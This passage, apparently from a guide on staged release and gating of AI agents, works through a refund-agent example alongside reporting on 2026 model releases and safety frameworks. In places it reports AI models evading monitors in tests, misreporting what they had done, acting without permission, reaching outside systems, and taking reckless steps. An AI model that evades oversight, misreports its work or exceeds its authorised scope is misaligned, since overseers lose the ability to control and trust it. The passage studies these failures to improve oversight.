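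The measures also have to track the failures that matter, which the measures for the GPT-4o update did not. Qin and colleagues describe an upgraded robot skill that grips 40% harder and skips an alignment check. It works faster and succeeds more often, so it would pass a canary release that tracks only speed and errors. But abnormal events rise from 5% to 18%, and the rollback procedure relied on the missing check. Similarly, a refund agent that stops reading the policy would answer faster and please more customers.

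Some harms take longer to appear than the stage lasts. Suppose the canary version handles 500 requests a day for two weeks and makes mistakes in 1% of its 7,000 cases. Customers notice a mistake only when their next monthly card statement arrives, zero to 30 days later. When the two weeks end, the average case is seven days old, so customers have noticed only about 23% (7 ÷ 30) of the 70 mistakes, or about 16. If the shop compared the complaint rate so far with the old version's long-run rate, the new version would appear to make only about a quarter as many mistakes as it does.

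The shop can wait another 30 days before it adds customers. For slower effects, it can leave a small random group on the old version after the wider release and compare the groups months later. In a statement of research priorities by more than 100 contributors, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) call for real-world trials of AI's effects on mental health, with a cautious, staged rollout like that of a clinical trial. Such trials would delay a product that may already help people, but a two-week trial can't measure an effect that takes six months to appear.

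### Wider access

Some recent releases have had very short stages. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI first released GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organisations on 3 September. *OpenAI releasing major upgrade to ChatGPT and Codex with GPT-6 Astra* (Hall, 2026) reports that OpenAI was rolling it out to Business and Pro customers a day later. One day may be enough to find a crash or an overloaded server, but it's too short to gather most of the evidence described above.

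OpenAI relied more on work done before the release and on continued monitoring. It had delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened its safeguards. It also limited the most advanced cybersecurity uses to a small group of testers. A monitor now covers all external use in which Astra operates tools. If the monitor pauses a task in ChatGPT or Codex, the user may be asked to review the action before the task continues. If the task runs through another company's software, it stops. OpenAI warns that the monitor will sometimes interrupt legitimate work.

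The monitor has limits too, since Astra sometimes evaded its monitors when OpenAI instructed it to. OpenAI stresses that these were adversarial tests and that Astra violated restrictions less often than Sol overall. But few alarms during a release are weaker evidence of safety if the model can avoid setting them off.

In October, OpenAI extended GPT-6 to everyone who uses ChatGPT, which it says is more than 1.2 billion people a week. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Rolls Out GPT-6 To All ChatGPT Users* reports that paying customers got it a day before free users. But paying customers received GPT-6 Sol and free users received GPT-6 Luna, so even a long trial with paying customers would have given only indirect evidence about Luna.

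In late September, OpenAI also held back GPT-6.1 Astra from public release because the model was not good enough at staying within its authorised scope. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that its replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out nearly two months later. OpenAI had briefly paused training of its most capable systems, and resumed only after cutting off the models' internet access.

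### More permissions

A system's good record encourages people to give it more freedom, which makes its remaining failures more serious. The *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* describes this happening inside Anthropic, where staff found the model so reliable that they often gave it more access and checked on it less than they had with earlier models. Its failures were rare, but in some of them it took reckless measures to complete a difficult task.

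The expected loss can rise even as the agent improves. Suppose a refund agent improves from one mistake in 500 cases to one in 2,000, and the shop responds by raising its refund limit, which increases the average overpayment from $40 to $400. Mistakes are a quarter as common but ten times as expensive, so the expected loss per case is 2.5 times as high.

Permissions can also grow soon after a release. On 29 September, less than four weeks after Astra came out, OpenAI (2026) updated its safety report with an appendix on "dots", always-on agents powered by Astra. An always-on agent is a different AI system from a model that waits for requests, even if both use the same network. The earlier evidence about Astra still helps, but it doesn't cover everything an always-on agent may do.

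The shop can test a new permission before granting it in full. Before raising the agent's limit for refunds without approval from $100 to $200, it can have the agent propose refunds between those amounts and let the approver decide. If she corrects 40 of 2,000 proposals, the agent would have gotten at least 2% of those refunds wrong without her. The shop can then review the 40 cases and perhaps raise the limit only for lost parcels, where the agent made no mistakes.

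Permissions can also differ permanently between users. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) reports that Anthropic released one underlying model under two names on 9 November. Claude Fable 5.2 is generally available, while Claude Mythos 5.2 has fewer cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open only to verified organisations and to some business customers through a security product. This arrangement lets defenders use abilities that Anthropic doesn't offer to everyone, but it depends on the verification working.

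### Rollback

Each of these stages is safer if the operator can return to the previous version, but a rollback can fail. In the robot simulations, Qin and colleagues changed the conditions after an upgrade, for example by adding sensor noise or delays, and then tried to restore the old version. This worked in 79.6% of 240 attempts. They calculate that the success rate would have fallen to 58.3% without a check before activation that recovery was possible. The simulator could restore the arm's earlier state instantly, which a real robot holding an object could not do.

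Software can fail in the same way. Suppose the new refund agent stores its notes about customers in a format that the old one can't read. After a rollback, the old version would lose track of every open case. The shop should roll back once on purpose during the canary release, when few customers depend on the new version, and check that the old version can still handle open cases.

Rollback also requires the old version to remain available. OpenAI set 23 December 2026 as the date for removing GPT-5.6 from ChatGPT, five weeks after it released GPT-6.2. TechRadar's *ChatGPT-5.6 fans mourn model’s demise as OpenAI confirms retirement date* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that it generally retires models two generations back to free up computing capacity. Some users objected that the newer models were worse for their work. TecAdmin reports that Anthropic has promised not to retire Fable 5.2 before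 9 November 2027. A shop that rents its model should find out such dates before it relies on rollback, and test a second fallback before the first is retired.

### Published weights

A developer can't roll back a model after publishing its *weights*, the numbers that make up the trained network, because anyone can copy them, remove the safeguards and run the model without supervision. The developer therefore controls only the release stages before publication.

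In 2019, OpenAI released GPT-2, an early text-writing model, in stages, publishing smaller versions before the full model. OpenAI couldn't take back a version once it was published, but it could look for misuse of a weaker model before publishing a stronger one. In *Claude Mythos*, the blogger thezvi writes that GPT-2 turned out to be harmless and the caution sounds funny now, but that the concern was reasonable at the time because OpenAI did not know what it had. The outcome supports those who thought the delay unnecessary, but OpenAI couldn't have relied on it in advance. A smaller model is also an imperfect guide to a larger one, which may have abilities the smaller one lacks.

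Bengio and colleagues recommend testing a model for the worst case before publishing it, including by deliberately retraining it for harmful purposes. If testers can restore a dangerous ability, other people probably can too. They also recommend removing dangerous material from the training data, which they consider currently the hardest safeguard to undo. Since neither measure is certain to work, they want societies to prepare for misuse as well.

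Withholding a model may only delay public access to similar capabilities. Bengio and colleagues report that the best open-weight models are 3 to 12 months behind the leading closed ones on common benchmarks, though the gap varies by capability. If that range holds for cybersecurity, an open-weight model as capable as Mythos Preview would appear between July 2026 and April 2027. That would give Project Glasswing's partners roughly 3 to 12 months to repair their software.

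## Deciding whether to expand, and testing again after changes

After two weeks with 5% of customers on the new refund agent, the shop has to decide whether to move to 25%. If nobody agreed beforehand what would justify that step, the product manager will argue for it because replies are faster, and the head of payments will argue against it because three refunds went to the wrong card. The shop can avoid most of this argument by writing down the conditions for expanding, called a gate, before anyone has seen a result.

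### Writing a gate

A usable gate has five parts. For the move to 25%, the shop might write:

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | The new version's rate of wrong refunds is less than 0.5 percentage points above the old version's, and it doesn't pay more than $100 without approval |
| Evidence | 7,700 live cases for each version, and 3,000 different attempts in the replica to get a large refund without approval |
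| Threshold | The upper 95% limit on the difference is below 0.5 points, and no unapproved payment goes out |
| Who may stop the expansion | The head of payments or the senior approver, each acting alone |
| If the results are late | The agent stays at 5% |

The threshold needs careful wording. A canary comparison usually raises an alarm when the new version is significantly worse. As a condition for expansion this works badly, because a small test seldom finds a significant difference, so a team that tests less passes more easily. The shop should instead have to show that the new version is not much worse, which statisticians call a *non-inferiority test*. Let d be the measured difference in failure rates, SE its standard error and m the largest rise that the shop will accept. The new version passes if

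d + 1.64 × SE < m

Suppose each version handles 7,700 cases, the old one fails on 77 of them (1%), and m is 0.5 points. The new version passes with up to 94 failures, and the usual alarm sounds only at 104. With 95 to 103 failures, the shop has shown neither that the new version is worse nor that it is acceptable, so it keeps the new version at 5% and collects more cases. With only 1,000 cases each, the new version would not pass even if it had the same number of failures as the old one.

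The last row of the table matters most when a launch date is close. Frenkel, Volz and Freedman report in *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* that two employees warned top executives about poor monitoring of new models during tests, months before OpenAI's agents attacked outside systems. The executives, who had release deadlines to meet, ignored them. A default written in advance makes it harder to treat missing evidence as permission to expand. OpenAI has since proposed such a default for training, according to 卜 in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese report on the company's new guidelines. A training run would pause automatically if nobody responded to a high-priority safety alert in time.

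### Absolute limits and comparisons

The sample gate combines a comparison with an absolute limit. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its policy on dangerous capabilities, relies on absolute levels. OpenAI does not release a model that reaches the "High" level until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. At the "Critical" level, it also requires safeguards during development, even if it doesn't plan to release the model. An absolute limit stays the same even if the previous model was bad, but someone still has to judge what counts as a sufficient reduction in risk.

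Comparing a new version with the previous one is often easier, because both can serve the same customers in the same weeks. The danger is that small declines add up. If the shop accepts a rise of just under 0.5 percentage points at each of four upgrades, the failure rate can go from 1% to almost 3% even though every version passes its gate. The shop can prevent this by comparing every version with one fixed reference version, or by adding a ceiling on the failure rate of, say, 1.5%.

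To decide whether the agent should do the work at all, the shop can compare it with the clerks. It should compare the money lost as well as the number of mistakes, because the agent may make fewer mistakes but costlier ones. For example, clerks may lose small sums through carelessness, while the agent occasionally sends $5,000 to a fraudster.

OpenAI has also called for limits on how far future systems may exceed human abilities, as described in *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). At each threshold, developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before going further. The proposal doesn't specify where the first threshold should be or how a developer would pass it.

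### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI based its decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra on a comparison with the previous model, GPT-6 Astra. It had planned an October 2026 release but announced on 28 September that it would not go ahead. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by thezvi, quotes a Wall Street Journal interview in which Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the new model had regressed in two areas. It was less honest with users about what it had and hadn't done. It also pressed ahead without asking permission, and at times turned to external tools and services even when that might be unsafe.

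Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model had otherwise improved, becoming more capable at complex tasks and less likely to stop before finishing a task. The improvement and the regression may be related, since an agent that has learnt to get past obstacles may also get past those people put there on purpose. Jain said that finding the balance remains difficult.

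Such a model could have passed a gate based on one combined score. Suppose a new refund agent finishes 90% of its cases instead of 80%, but stays within its permissions in 90% instead of 95%. The average of the two scores rises from 87.5% to 90%. The shop needs a separate threshold for each score, so that finishing more cases can't make up for unauthorised refunds.

OpenAI shelved a planned product because of its own test results, which is better evidence than a policy document that its tests can stop a release. However, Jain described the bar in words rather than numbers, telling reporters that the model "didn't quite meet" it, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI had set the threshold before it saw the results. OpenAI also lost less by shelving the model than it might seem, because it hoped to train the same base model further and had released GPT-6 Astra less than a month earlier.

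### Safety cases before training

On the day it announced that decision, OpenAI also proposed a check much earlier in development. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The summer's incidents, in which agents reached outside systems during training and tests, had shown that danger can arise before release.

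Ideally, these documents would be *safety cases*, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Whoever writes one divides a large claim into smaller ones, gives evidence for each, and explains why the smaller claims together establish the large one. That explanation is easy to neglect. Ariane's engineers had evidence that their inertial units had passed severe tests, but no evidence that those tests covered the new rocket's flight.

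Four claims that Apollo Research, an outside assessor, will test at OpenAI show how the pieces depend on each other. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, lists them:

- Training did not reward models for subverting their developers.
- Strong tests do not bring out subversion.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- Monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

The third claim depends on the fourth, because if a model can plan without leaving visible reasoning, a clean record of internal use may mean only that nobody saw the attempts. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months and will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not findings that are merely unfavourable.

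OpenAI's new guidelines also change who can refuse approval. Under the 2025 framework, an internal advisory group recommends safeguards, the leadership accepts or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions. 卜 reports that under the new guidelines, a head of research or vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist each review the case, and any one of them can stop the run. Before these reviews, another member of the team looks for gaps and writes a dissent report, and the training team has to reply to it.

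The three reviewers read the same documents and may miss the same problems, so the dissent report may help more than a fourth reviewer would. Vetoes also stop safe runs. If each reviewer wrongly vetoes 10% of safe runs, and their errors are independent, the three together block 27%. thezvi would also give vetoes to the board and to technical staff, so that the power isn't held at only one level of management.

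The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not internal or external use. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a wider process in which a model needs a safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and another before release. During training, when OpenAI knows least about the model's behaviour, it relies mainly on isolation and monitoring. As the model gains more access, OpenAI relies increasingly on alignment and on controls in the surrounding system, so the evidence used to approve employee use is not enough on its own to approve release.

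OpenAI calls safety cases an aspiration and acknowledges that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. thezvi thinks the list of measures is good but doubts that completing it would make a sufficiently advanced model safe. He also wants an attempted breach to count as an incident even when a safeguard stops it. According to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*, David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, blames the company's culture rather than a missing rule. Culture matters because a veto does little good if people expect to suffer for using it.

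### What waiting costs

OpenAI's pauses show how such gates can delay development. In August 2026, it stopped reinforcement learning on models intended for release for two weeks. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI kept its largest planned run on hold for longer and first used smaller runs to check its safeguards and the models' behaviour. OpenAI said that the stricter requirements had caused significant costs and delays. Its expanded monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing used by the monitored models. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, customers can expect to wait longer for new agents.

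Delay can also be the less safe choice. If the old refund agent makes mistakes in 1% of cases and the new one in 0.5%, two more weeks of testing at 10,000 requests a day mean about 700 additional mistakes. The shop has to set that against the chance that the new agent has a fault nobody has found. Let q be the chance of a serious fault, s the chance that further testing would reveal it, L the loss if the shop released it anyway, and D the cost of waiting. Waiting pays if

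q × s × L > D

If there is a 10% chance of a fault that would cost $300,000, a test that catches 80% of such faults is worth $24,000. If waiting for the test costs $20,000, the shop should wait. A test that catches only half of them is worth $15,000, which is less than the cost of waiting, so the shop should either improve the test or go ahead. A pause helps only if people learn something during it or engineers use the time to improve a safeguard.

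A company deciding whether to pause also has to consider competitors it can't control. If it pauses and a rival builds the same thing a month later, the world gets the risk anyway and the cautious company loses customers. This argument influenced Anthropic's policy. An early edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which compared three companies' policies, found that all three set conditions for halting development if safeguards were insufficient. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in force since 24 February 2026, dropped the company's pledge to pause whenever its safeguards were inadequate. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

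The new condition is reasonable if pausing alone achieves nothing. But it removes the commitment when rivals are close, which is also when a company is most tempted to cut its tests short. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra when thezvi thought Anthropic had the stronger models, which suggests that a company can sometimes hold back without a lead. Giving up one release is much easier than giving up development as a whole, though. Shared rules would reduce the disadvantage of being cautious, but they lack general support. Mediafax's *Cercetători concediați de OpenAI denunță riscurile legate de inteligența artificială* reports that the Trump administration and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg oppose a slowdown.

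### What to test again

Passing a gate gives the shop evidence about one configuration of the system. When someone changes that configuration, the shop has to decide which results still hold.

| What changes | What can go wrong | The least to run again |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Decisions, tone and the use of every tool | All tests that include the model, then shadow running and a new canary release |
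| Prompt (the agent's instructions) | A sentence added for lost parcels alters decisions about damaged ones | All end-to-end tasks, several times each |
| Tool | Units, error messages or time limits no longer match | The tool's own tests, its contract tests and every task that calls it |
| Permission | Old mistakes cost more, and new ones become possible | Tests of fraud and approval at the new limit |
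| Serving software | Answers get worse on some machines or at busy times | A fixed set of cases on every type of server |

If the shop has recorded which versions each result depended on, it can skip the tests that a change doesn't affect. When the model changes, the result of the refund tool's test for repeated payments still holds, because that test didn't use the model. A changed prompt needs some of the widest retesting, even though it looks like the smallest item in the table, because the model reads the whole prompt before every decision.

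The shop should also repeat the main tests on fixed dates, because some changes arrive unannounced. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* describes similar commitments by OpenAI under EU rules. OpenAI must revise its safety report on a model if further training changes what the model can do or if new integrations increase the risk. For its most capable models, it also checks at least every six months whether the reports need updating.

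### Three faults under an unchanged model

The last row of the table is the easiest to overlook, because the model's name and weights stay the same. In *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published in September 2025, Anthropic explained why Claude's answers had become worse for some users during August and early September. It found three overlapping faults in the software and machines that ran its models:

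- A routing error sent some requests to servers that Anthropic had set up for much longer conversations.
- A wrong setting on some servers occasionally made very unlikely words probable, so that Thai or Chinese characters appeared in answers to English questions.
- A change to the code that picks the next word exposed a hidden bug in a compiler, the program that translates code for the chips. The software could then drop the most probable word from consideration.

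Users noticed the problem before Anthropic understood it. Anthropic's evaluations had missed what users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The symptoms also differed between platforms, which made the reports look contradictory. If a customer had tested the model carefully in July, the results would have been accurate then but out of date once the service's behavior changed.

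Averages can hide faults like these. Suppose 2% of the refund agent's requests go to a faulty type of server, where the agent fails 21% of the time instead of 1%. The overall failure rate rises only from 1% to 1.4%, and the shop would need about 11,600 cases in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase. If the shop logs which type of server answered each request, a few dozen cases from the faulty type are enough. A shop that rents its model usually can't see the server type, so it has to ask the supplier to record it or send its own test cases often enough to reach every type.

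### Changes approved in advance

If every new policy document needs a meeting and a two-week trial, the shop will either stop updating its agent or stop following its rules. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has dealt with the same difficulty in medical devices that contain AI. A manufacturer normally has to apply again before it makes a significant change to such a device. Under a *predetermined change control plan*, it asks the FDA to authorise particular future changes when it first applies. The plan has three parts:

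1. A description of the planned changes, specific enough for the agency to assess.
2. A protocol for developing, testing and introducing each change, including the results that it must achieve.
3. An assessment of the benefits and risks, including the combined effect of all the changes.

If a change fits the plan and passes its tests, the manufacturer can make it without a new application. A change outside the plan, such as using the device for another purpose, goes back to the agency.

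The shop could write a similar plan. Its staff could replace a refund policy on any weekday if retrieval returns the right document for at least 196 of 200 questions and the agent applies the new rule correctly in 40 prepared cases. A new payment tool would still have to go through the full gate. No outside regulator would check the plan, so the people who will use it shouldn't be the only ones to approve it. The plan can also miss problems that its tests don't measure. For example, the changes behind the sycophantic GPT-4o update would have met a plan that didn't measure sycophancy.

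### Who answers for the whole system

The refund agent's model comes from one company and its payment service from another. The shop combined them, so it is the integrator. Even when a fault begins with a supplier, customers will hold the shop responsible, much as the tribunal held Air Canada responsible for its chatbot.

A supplier's safety case doesn't fill this gap. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) explicitly excludes firms that build products on another company's model. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers OpenAI's own models under European and Californian law. The shop may learn from such documents that a model is unlikely to help with a cyberattack, but not whether the model will pay for the same boots twice.

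Aerospace has a more settled approach, with mandatory integration audits for all aircraft. Davis and colleagues describe three conditions for these audits: independent outside auditors, a traceable process that follows a recognised standard, and tests at the same level as the requirement. The audits still depend on people carrying them out properly. Two Boeing 737 MAX 8 crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. Davis and colleagues name two integration failures as main contributors: Boeing updated the control software without adequate review, and pilots lacked training in how to respond to its errors.

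A search for comparable practices in AI screened 4,259 documents and found 58 on audits that look beyond the model. Of these, 65.5% proposed or discussed an audit method instead of applying an existing one. Fewer than 5% referred to an established standard or certification, and most audits had no independent outside auditor. About a quarter involved outside suppliers, and suppliers and integrators rarely worked together to trace a fault from one to the other. The search ended in November 2024 and covered mainly academic databases, so it misses recent work and many internal company audits.

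The EU's AI Act distinguishes a general-purpose model from the system that an integrator builds with it. Davis and colleagues report that the Act places only two duties directly on general-purpose systems: marking AI-generated output and cooperating with the authorities. Neither would give the shop the information it needs to test an inherited fault. It also remains unclear how much an integrator can modify a model before taking on further legal duties.

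Until the law is clearer, the companies can at least write down who does what. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) offer a matrix of each party's responsibilities at every stage of a system's life, with interview questions to check whether people meet them. So far they have tried the method on two systems and discussed it with six experts. For the refund agent, the model supplier might promise notice of changes and a record of which server answered each request. The payment company would maintain a realistic test service. The shop would test the combined system, be able to switch it off and answer to customers.

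The contract should also name someone the shop can reach in an emergency. Davis and colleagues recount how Belo, an Argentine financial start-up, lost access to Anthropic's Claude without warning. This disrupted the service for more than 60 accounts, and Belo's only recourse was a Google Form.
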